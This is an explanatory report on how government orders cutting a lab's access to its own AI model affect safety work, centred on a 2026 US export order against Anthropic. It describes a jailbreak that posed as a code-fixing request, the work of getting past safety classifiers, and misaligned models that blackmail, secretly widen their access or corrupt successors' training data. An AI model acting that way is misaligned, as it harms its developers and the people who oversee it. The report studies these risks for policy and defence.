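# What happens to safety work when regulators cut a lab's access to its own model

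## What it means to cut a lab off from its own model

A "lab" is a company that builds advanced AI models. It normally decides who may use them, but a government can forbid it to sell a model and can also forbid its own staff to use it. A suspension is a government order that temporarily stops some or all use of a named model. The main case so far is the export-control order that the US government issued against the developer Anthropic in June 2026. Such orders complicate safety work, because many of the people who look for dangers in a model work for the company that built it and need to use the model to find them.

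A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which the company produces by training. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy or alter the model. Running it to get outputs is called inference, and most customers of the big American labs get only inference. They send text to the company's servers and receive text back, while the weights stay on those servers.

Internal use, meaning any use of a model by the company that built it, starts well before customers get access. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, announced the model on 7 April, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. During internal use, staff test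 the model and also use it to write code, review code and design experiments.

Even after releasing a model, companies keep versions that customers never see, including "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code.

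A ban on sales doesn't stop work inside the lab. Customers lose the model, but staff, including safety staff, can keep using it, perhaps with more time than they had before. Outside researchers do lose something, since they often study a model through the same public service as customers. A ban on internal use stops safety staff from using the model, along with everyone else at the lab. Anthropic's voluntary measures show that release and internal use can be restricted separately. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and separately adopted a waiting period for one kind of internal use.

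Much existing regulation is designed to control public release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product law, which assumes that risk begins when a product reaches the market. One US bill they examine defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not cover a model that the company kept to itself. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, warns that holding back public release can backfire unless development and internal use slow down too.

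### Five levels of access

An order that cuts "access" may cut several different things. This section separates five, ordered roughly from the least power over the model to the most.

Reading stored logs is the lightest form of access, since it doesn't require running the model. A log records what people and programs sent to the model, what it returned, and any commands it issued to other software. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show what logs can and cannot reveal. An AI assistant at a financial advisory firm begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can search its logs, prompts and tool records for a planted instruction or a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, but it cannot inspect the model. If the cause was poisoned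 training data, only the company that built the model has the evidence to test for it.

A tester who can run the model can try thousands of new prompts, or replay an incident by running the model again from the recorded start to see how often, and under what conditions, the behaviour repeats. OpenAI uses a related method before release, feeding past conversations to a candidate model to estimate how often undesired behaviour appears. Which version a person may run matters a good deal. Delaney and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, using a helpful-only version because refusals would have hidden the model's real ability. Even with generous access, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no sample of prompts can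 efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it turns input into output. Researchers can search them for patterns that accompany lying, for example, or alter them mid-computation and see what changes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for deception and other behaviour that could lead to loss of control need access to activations. A model produces activations only while it runs, and companies rarely store them, so in practice this level of access includes the one before it.

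Fine-tuning trains a model further on data the user chooses, producing a changed copy. An evaluator may use it to draw out an ability that the model does not show when prompted. A safety team may use it to build a deliberately misaligned model that pursues sabotage, then check whether the company's monitoring catches it. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. A company can offer it through an ordinary customer interface without showing users the model's activations, so the five levels are only roughly in order.

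Holding the weights differs from the kinds of access above because a person with the file can do all of those things on any sufficiently powerful hardware, with no log and no limit on use, and nobody can later withdraw the permission. Some work requires the file itself, such as comparing two sets of weights number by number to see what a round of training changed, but most does not. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let an evaluator use activations and other internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Still, somebody must hold the weights for anyone to run, inspect or fine-tune the model, so an order to delete them would end every kind of access except reading logs and other saved records.

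Researchers often reduce all this to "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" access, but anyone drafting an order should avoid those terms because their definitions vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use grey-box access to mean logs and deployment records without the model's internals, while Charnock and colleagues include some activations and fine-tuning. A clause permitting "grey-box safety research" could therefore allow almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the definition used.

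### Studying the model and using it as a tool

Safety researchers need models both as subjects to study and as tools. They study a model when they red-team it (attack it or its safeguards on purpose to find weaknesses), do interpretability research (examine its internal workings) or investigate an incident. As an example of models used as tools, Delaney and colleagues describe language models that review code written by other models for signs of sabotage. Companies also use models to run tests automatically and to write the software that safety researchers need.

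The effect of a suspension depends on whether safety work studies the model or uses it as a tool. Work that studies the model has no substitute for it, because testing an older model will not show why this one deceived a tester. Work that uses the model as a tool can often continue with another, at some loss of quality. But tool work can fail faster. A suspension delays an interpretability study, whereas a monitor that loses its model immediately leaves the system it was watching unmonitored, unless someone stops that system as well.

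A lab can use a model as a research tool and study it in the same session, as when the model generates attacks on a copy of itself. If an order permitted only one of these uses, the engineers would not know whether they could run the session.

The table lists the minimum access a person needs to do each kind of work at all, though doing it well may require more.

| Safety work | Role of the model | Least access needed |
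|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the events of an incident | Studied | Stored logs |
| Replaying an incident | Studied | Running the model, plus the logs |
| Red-teaming with prompts | Studied | Running the model |
| Interpretability | Studied | Activations |
| Drawing out hidden abilities by further training | Studied | Fine-tuning |
| Comparing weights to find what training altered | Studied | The weights |
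| Monitoring other AI systems | Tool | Running the model |
| Automated testing of other models | Tool | Running the model |
| Research coding | Tool | Running the model, with permission to read and change code |

All the tool work is at the second level. An order that let staff run the model through a logged interface could preserve this work and the simpler kinds of study. Deeper study needs access to activations, fine-tuning or the weights, which a regulator worried about security will be least willing to allow.

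### Why a regulator might reach inside the company

Restrictions on internal use can be justified. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that EU law may already cover models that a company never releases. A regulator might have at least four dangers in mind, and they require different orders.

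The first is theft, or diversion of the model to a foreign state or a criminal group. The developer permanently loses control of a stolen model, and the thief can train away its safeguards. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a group that tests frontier models, argues that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security threat. Anthropic seems to take this seriously. Constantin reports that it delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. The cut that fits this danger is at the top of the scale, where fewer people and machines hold the weights. Access to raw activations may need limits too, since Charnock and colleagues warn that they can help someone reverse-engineer a model. A ban on running the model may remove copies from some servers, but it is a poor remedy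 by itself because a thief can still steal weights that nobody is using.

Misuse by insiders needs nearly the opposite treatment. An employee who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon only needs permission to run the model, ideally a version without refusals, so locking up the weights wouldn't stop them. It would help to let fewer people use versions with reduced safeguards, log everything they do, and require a second person to approve sensitive operations. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators approximate counts of staff with each kind of access (inference, fine-tuning, weights), and a separate count for versions with reduced safeguards. With those figures, a regulator could shrink one group without affecting the others. But red-teamers legitimately need the versions with reduced safeguards, so a regulator who cuts access by version has to name the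 people who keep it.

A model can also do harm by itself while the company uses it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats a model whose goals differ from its developer's as a kind of disloyal employee, and lists behaviour that researchers have already observed in experiments, such as blackmail and secretly expanding its own access. Delaney and colleagues add the possibility that a model corrupts its successors' training data or tests, which could be hard to detect and could compound over time. If regulators are worried about this kind of harm, the order should remove the model's access to company code, training systems and the network, but let people study it in a closed environment. A blanket ban would rightly stop a suspect model from checking other systems' code, but it would also stop researchers from studying the model that most needs it. A closed environment is only a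 partial solution because, as Delaney and colleagues concede, arguments that rest on such controls weaken once a model surpasses people at software engineering and cybersecurity.

The last danger is AI that speeds up its own development until nobody can keep track of it. This has become the most active part of the debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks for legislation that includes speed limits on self-improvement. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Such a wait restricts access by purpose, since the weights stay where they are and the same people may run the model, but not for that kind of research.

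annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter version. The developer would file a short fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency. Such a rule protects work that studies the new model and suspends work that uses it as a tool, safety work included. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let labs use only publicly released models in their internal research and development, which ties internal use to the very release decision that other proposals keep separate.

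Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a waiting period. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. These estimates come from a single forecasting model, so how much a waiting period would achieve remains uncertain. But if the reasoning is right, a short wait should also do little to slow safety researchers who use the new model only as a tool.

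A cut by purpose is also the hardest of these to define. Kwon and Casper observe that the same internal use can be ordinary operation and product development at once. An engineer who has the model write software for inspecting training runs is doing safety work, but colleagues may later use that software to make training more efficient. A regulator would first need to know what the company uses the model for. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

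## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic restricted access by nationality, regardless of purpose. A foreign researcher on Anthropic's own staff needed a licence, just as a customer in Beijing did, whether to attack the model's safeguards or to write marketing copy. The dispute can be reconstructed in some detail from news reports and both sides' statements, but far less is public about what happened to safety work in the meantime.

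### From release to recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance, and the government responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Glasswing then caused a second dispute. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and later learned that Anthropic had added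 about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the crisis. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and had told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they suggested raising it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

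A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no end date. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

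Under the letter, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Some early testers also kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

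On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the passages in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

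| Dates | Customers | Anthropic's foreign staff | Anthropic's US staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for partners | No export restriction | No export restriction |
| 12–26 June | Neither model | Neither model without a licence | Letter permitted both; actual access not public |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Mythos 5 permitted; Fable 5 only with a licence | Letter permitted both; actual access not public |
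| From 30 June | Fable 5 back on 1 July; Mythos 5 access widening | No export restriction | No export restriction |

### How an export rule reached researchers at their desks

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods, because an engineer who learns how to make a controlled product can take that knowledge abroad without shipping anything. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, which lawyers call a deemed export. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They write plans that set out who may see which technology, and apply for licences in the few cases that need one.

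The June letter applied the rule far more broadly. It named every country, so a Canadian needed a licence just as a Chinese citizen did. It also treated access to a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this novel because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Under the letter, a foreign researcher in San Francisco who typed a prompt into Mythos 5 and read the answer was receiving an export.

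Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, impose a licence requirement on a single company without first publishing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it also meant that nobody outside the department had to consider how the order would affect research.

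Applying for licences would not have restored the staff's access quickly. According to Just Security, each deemed-export application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. While an application is pending, the company must keep that employee away from the controlled work. A lab with many foreign researchers would have had to file many applications during a dispute that lasted less than three weeks.

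Lawful permanent residents of the United States (green-card holders) do not count as foreign persons under these rules. Much of the public discussion left this out. Anthropic's announcement referred to "foreign national" employees, and some reporters wrote that only US citizens could use the models. A company that followed the announcement's wording instead of the letter's could have denied access to researchers whom the order did not restrict.

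The government may have meant the order to cover Anthropic's foreign employees. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and dropped the idea from an executive order of 2 June after the industry objected. Alternatively, the order may have covered them only because the legal tool the government chose came with deemed-export wording. Either way, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 four days before he lifted the rest of the controls, which suggests the government did not consider it essential to keep them out.

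### The government's case

The letter gave a national security reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The regulation Lutnick cited requires an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such users, not proof that it has already happened.

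Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for that risk. The company has written that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities, restricted by filters, and Amazon's researchers got past one of those filters within days of the model's release. Anthropic forbids use of its products from within China, but it conceded that it could not reliably verify its users' nationality. An official could reasonably conclude that mainly filters kept a foreign intelligence service from using the model's full abilities, and that someone had just found a way past one. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

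Officials also had an answer to the objection that rival models could do the same things. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, cites an administration official who said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level. If so, the government could worry more about what a better jailbreak might extract than about what Amazon's prompts already had.

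A temporary shutdown could be useful even if nobody can make a model immune to jailbreaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The delay would have given defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers could use the models to find them.

The administration presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan reports that White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call, and told Congress that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

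Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a more serious suspicion, that people linked to China had gained access. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

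These reasons support some restriction on access, but they are weak reasons for restricting it by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while the British government lost a tool for defending its networks. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, similarly complained that export controls kept out allies just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyberdefence. The reasons are even weaker for restricting Anthropic's own employees. A flaw in the public filters gives outsiders new abilities, but it gives little to a researcher whose job already includes working behind those filters. The danger from such a researcher would be theft or deliberate misuse, and officials offered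 no public evidence of either.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases.

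By 30 June Anthropic had test results to support this argument. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found for Amazon, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. If a Chinese model could already do this work, Chinese intelligence could have obtained these particular results without Fable 5.

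Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and said "it's not a jailbreak", describing the prompts as ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. People close to the matter told the Financial Times, in the report The Irish Times carried, that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days before the release.

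Anthropic also objected to the process, though not to the idea that a government may block a model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the letter. The company wanted such powers to come from a statute with a transparent and fair procedure grounded in technical facts, but the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern.

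Officials and Anthropic disagree about the alleged refusal less than it first appears. Officials portrayed Amodei as unavailable, while the company replied that he was on the phone with the administration within an hour and fifteen minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Both sides agree that they spoke and that Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. Anthropic also seems to have resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to work on a fix. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix of this kind would take weeks, so if the deadline really was 90 minutes, withdrawal was the only demand Anthropic could have met in time.

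Anthropic has the stronger argument about Amazon's report. It is less convincing about the larger worry, because the company itself expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks. But that worry already existed on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead, and remained on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now presented". It is still unclear how much of the change came from the technical repair and how much from Anthropic's promises to cooperate.

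### The repair

Anthropic described Amazon's technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Fable 5 then identified a number of vulnerabilities, and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Programmers make such requests every day, and a model can't repair a flaw without finding it first. A filter that looks for malicious wording will therefore miss an attacker who asks the model to fix code.

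Anthropic responded with a new safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. The company had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only material within that margin, well short of anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached the margin but exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

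The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well the classifier would perform if an attacker changed the approach.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user may get much the same help unless that model's separate safeguards intervene. The classifier limits access to Fable 5's unusual abilities, but it has probably done little to reduce public access to the ability that Amazon demonstrated.

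Anthropic also reported that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. The company didn't publish a false alarm rate, so outsiders can't compare the added protection with the disruption to ordinary programmers, including those trying to secure their own software.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising for the old set, because the same department had restricted the model after a report of a flaw in those safeguards. However, Anthropic gave the conclusion without the test results, and strong safeguards can still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

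Anthropic also made promises that will take up its safety staff's time. It will give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic and the government lacked when they disagreed in June. The scale would score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could learn the technique.

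### What happened to safety work

Just Security reports that, because of the order, Anthropic barred its foreign employees from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The second letter allowed them to use Mythos 5 again after 14 days, and they were allowed to use Fable 5 after 18. As reported, neither letter made an exception for safety research.

The dispute also took up safety staff's time. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites the administration as saying that Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, who all work on red-teaming or safeguards, would meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Reuters reported that technical staff met officials almost every day in the first days of the dispute. Some of this was safety work, since it led to the new classifier, but the government's complaint determined what staff worked on.

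It is not publicly known whether employees who were US citizens or permanent residents kept using the models internally. The letter did not forbid it, and Anthropic's announcements mention disabling the models only for "customers" and "users". The company could reasonably have kept these employees' access, since it could identify them far more easily than it could identify the citizens and permanent residents among millions of customers. But shutting off all access for a few days while lawyers studied the letter, which threatened criminal penalties, would also have been reasonable.

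The repair is the best evidence that someone could still run Fable 5 during the suspension. Anthropic measured how often the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique and described what the model might reveal when the classifier missed it. CAISI also tested the new safeguards. Anthropic published all of this on the day the controls ended, so the tests almost certainly took place while they were in force. Testers can check a classifier on stored prompts alone, but they need to run the model to see how it responds to prompts the classifier misses. Most likely, US staff, CAISI's researchers or both ran Fable 5 during the suspension.

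Anthropic has not said who trained the classifier or which model they used, only that it did the training while "working closely with the government". Foreign staff could have contributed without using either restricted model, for instance by writing training software or using Opus 4.8 to generate examples of the technique. From 26 June they could also use Mythos 5, but until the controls ended they still needed a licence to run Fable 5, the version with the disputed filters.

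The clearest account of the mood at Anthropic is a New York Times report, excerpted in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Managers first told staff that the problem was foreign companies' access, and later that someone had found a major vulnerability. Employees asked one another what to tell clients and whether the order would hurt the company's plan to sell shares. Six days after the letter, Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers and described themselves as in a holding pattern. The excerpt documents confusion among staff in general, but it doesn't include any safety researcher's account of an experiment that stopped.

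No reliable source identifies a researcher whom the order shut out. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had lost access. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful AI* corrected this in its text, explaining that Karpathy was exempt because he holds a green card. It described Chris Olah, a co-founder known for interpretability research, as exempt for the same reason. It listed the philosopher Amanda Askell among those affected but gave no source for her status, and Anthropic declined to confirm details about individuals.

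Researchers outside the company lost access too, since Anthropic had turned Fable 5 off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test the safeguards before launch and, as a foreign government body, would have needed a licence to continue. Anthropic's announcements do not mention whether the institute got one. The shutdown removed one reason for urgency, because the public could not misuse a model that was offline. But if Anthropic kept using the model itself, the risks from that use needed as much study as before.

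Nobody has published a measurement of the safety work that Anthropic lost. It would need to include at least how many safety researchers lost access, which projects stopped and how much work they could move to Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not publish figures on its foreign staff, so even the number of researchers who lost access is not public. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes many citizens and permanent residents whom the order did not cover, so the order could have shut out a much smaller share of Anthropic's researchers.

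## Working out what an order covers

The words "foreign person" in the June letter determined which of Anthropic's researchers needed a licence. An order under a different law could stop all of them, or none. An order's reach depends on its wording and on what the law allows officials to order, so a company has to read both.

Most of the powers in this section exist only in bills and drafts. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. US officials can already send export-control letters, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 is in force and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but both mainly require companies to publish and report information. The White House has begun setting deadlines for labs through a new task force.

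### Six questions to ask

The questions below are in sequence because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if an order doesn't cover the model, nobody needs to work out which staff it covers.

1. Which model, and which derivatives? An order may name a product, a version or a particular set of weights. Labs keep many relatives of each model, such as helpful-only versions, fine-tuned copies, compressed copies and smaller models trained on its outputs. An order that names only the product leaves the status of all these open.
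2. Which people? It may bind the whole company, staff of certain nationalities, contractors, customers or outside evaluators. Job titles matter less than the legal category a person falls into.
3. Which operations? Inference, fine-tuning, copying and reading logs are separate acts, but a verb such as "use" or "access" may include all of them. A ban on inference also ends interpretability work, even if the order never mentions research.
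4. Which places? The researcher, the servers and the backup copy of the weights may be in three countries.
5. Until when? An order may end on a date, end when the company meets a condition, or have no end at all. A team that knows it will lose a model for two weeks can pause a study. A team that doesn't know may have to abandon it.
6. Who can grant relief? The company needs to know which official or court can narrow the order, how quickly, and whether the order stays in force meanwhile.

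### Export-control letters

The June letter was clear about which models, people and places it covered, but less clear about which operations, because export law controls exports and transfers and has no separate terms for inference or fine-tuning. Copying weights to a server in Dublin is plainly an export. Running the model on a server in Virginia is not an export if the user is American.

It is less clear whether an order covers fine-tuned copies and logs. A fine-tuned copy is mostly the same model, so a cautious lawyer would treat it as covered. If a foreign researcher reading the model's answer as it appears counts as an export, reading the same answer in a log the next day could count too. The government has not said that it takes this view, but the view follows from the theory behind the letter, and it would deny a foreign investigator even the lightest level of access.

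That theory is open to doubt, partly because it broke with the Commerce Department's long-held view of remote software use. The department's AI rule of January 2025, which it abandoned that May, also controlled only the weights of the most advanced closed models, not the text they produce. And the deemed-export rule applies only to "technology" and "source code". A working exploit might qualify as one of these. A marketing slogan can't, but the letter required a licence for that too.

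A company would struggle to get a court to resolve these doubts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a company would mainly have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. No court ruled on the June controls before they ended. A lab that receives another such letter will therefore have to comply first, even if its lawyers doubt the legal basis.

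### The EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Although the Act calls these requests, a provider that refuses one risks a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

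Restriction, withdrawal and recall come from product law and concern the supply of a model to others. On the natural reading, a provider that pulled its model from the European market could still let its own researchers use it. The power to demand that a provider reduce a risk is broader. If the Commission were concerned about something the model did inside the company, it might use this power to seek limits on internal use, though the article does not explicitly mention internal use.

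The Act's recitals explain the law but are not binding. One would exempt a model from the duties on general-purpose models if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption may cover some safety work but not all of it. A model that helps engineers plan experiments might qualify, but one that monitors a customer-facing system for misuse probably does not, because the service depends on it.

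The Act also has two research exclusions, but neither helps a lab much when its commercial model is under an order. One covers models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development only before a model goes on the market. Researchers would have to rely on the fact that a withdrawal concerns supply, not on any right to continue their work.

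The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. It can also accept the provider's commitments, make them binding and close the matter. A provider could use the dialogue to offer continued testing under agreed conditions. After that, it would have to seek relief from the EU courts.

### Rules that require reports and audits

SB 53 regulates internal use without giving any official the power to stop it. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. The law is fairly lenient toward research. Giving a model to an outside party mainly for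 evaluation does not count as deploying it, and a developer does not have to report a model that deceives it during a test designed to provoke deception.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely, but with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law has a procedure for an official to suspend a model. The laws still matter to someone who writes or challenges an order, because the reports they require may be the only official record of how a lab was using a model internally. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

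Congress could override both states. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes a June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. More recent federal bills have moved away from this.

The federal executive has acted without a new statute. In October the White House unveiled its Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This demand is far from a suspension, but auditors need access, so a lab that later receives a stop order will have to find out whether its auditors may keep working. It should also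 ask which statute authorizes any instruction from the force, since a White House body generally needs one to compel a private company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

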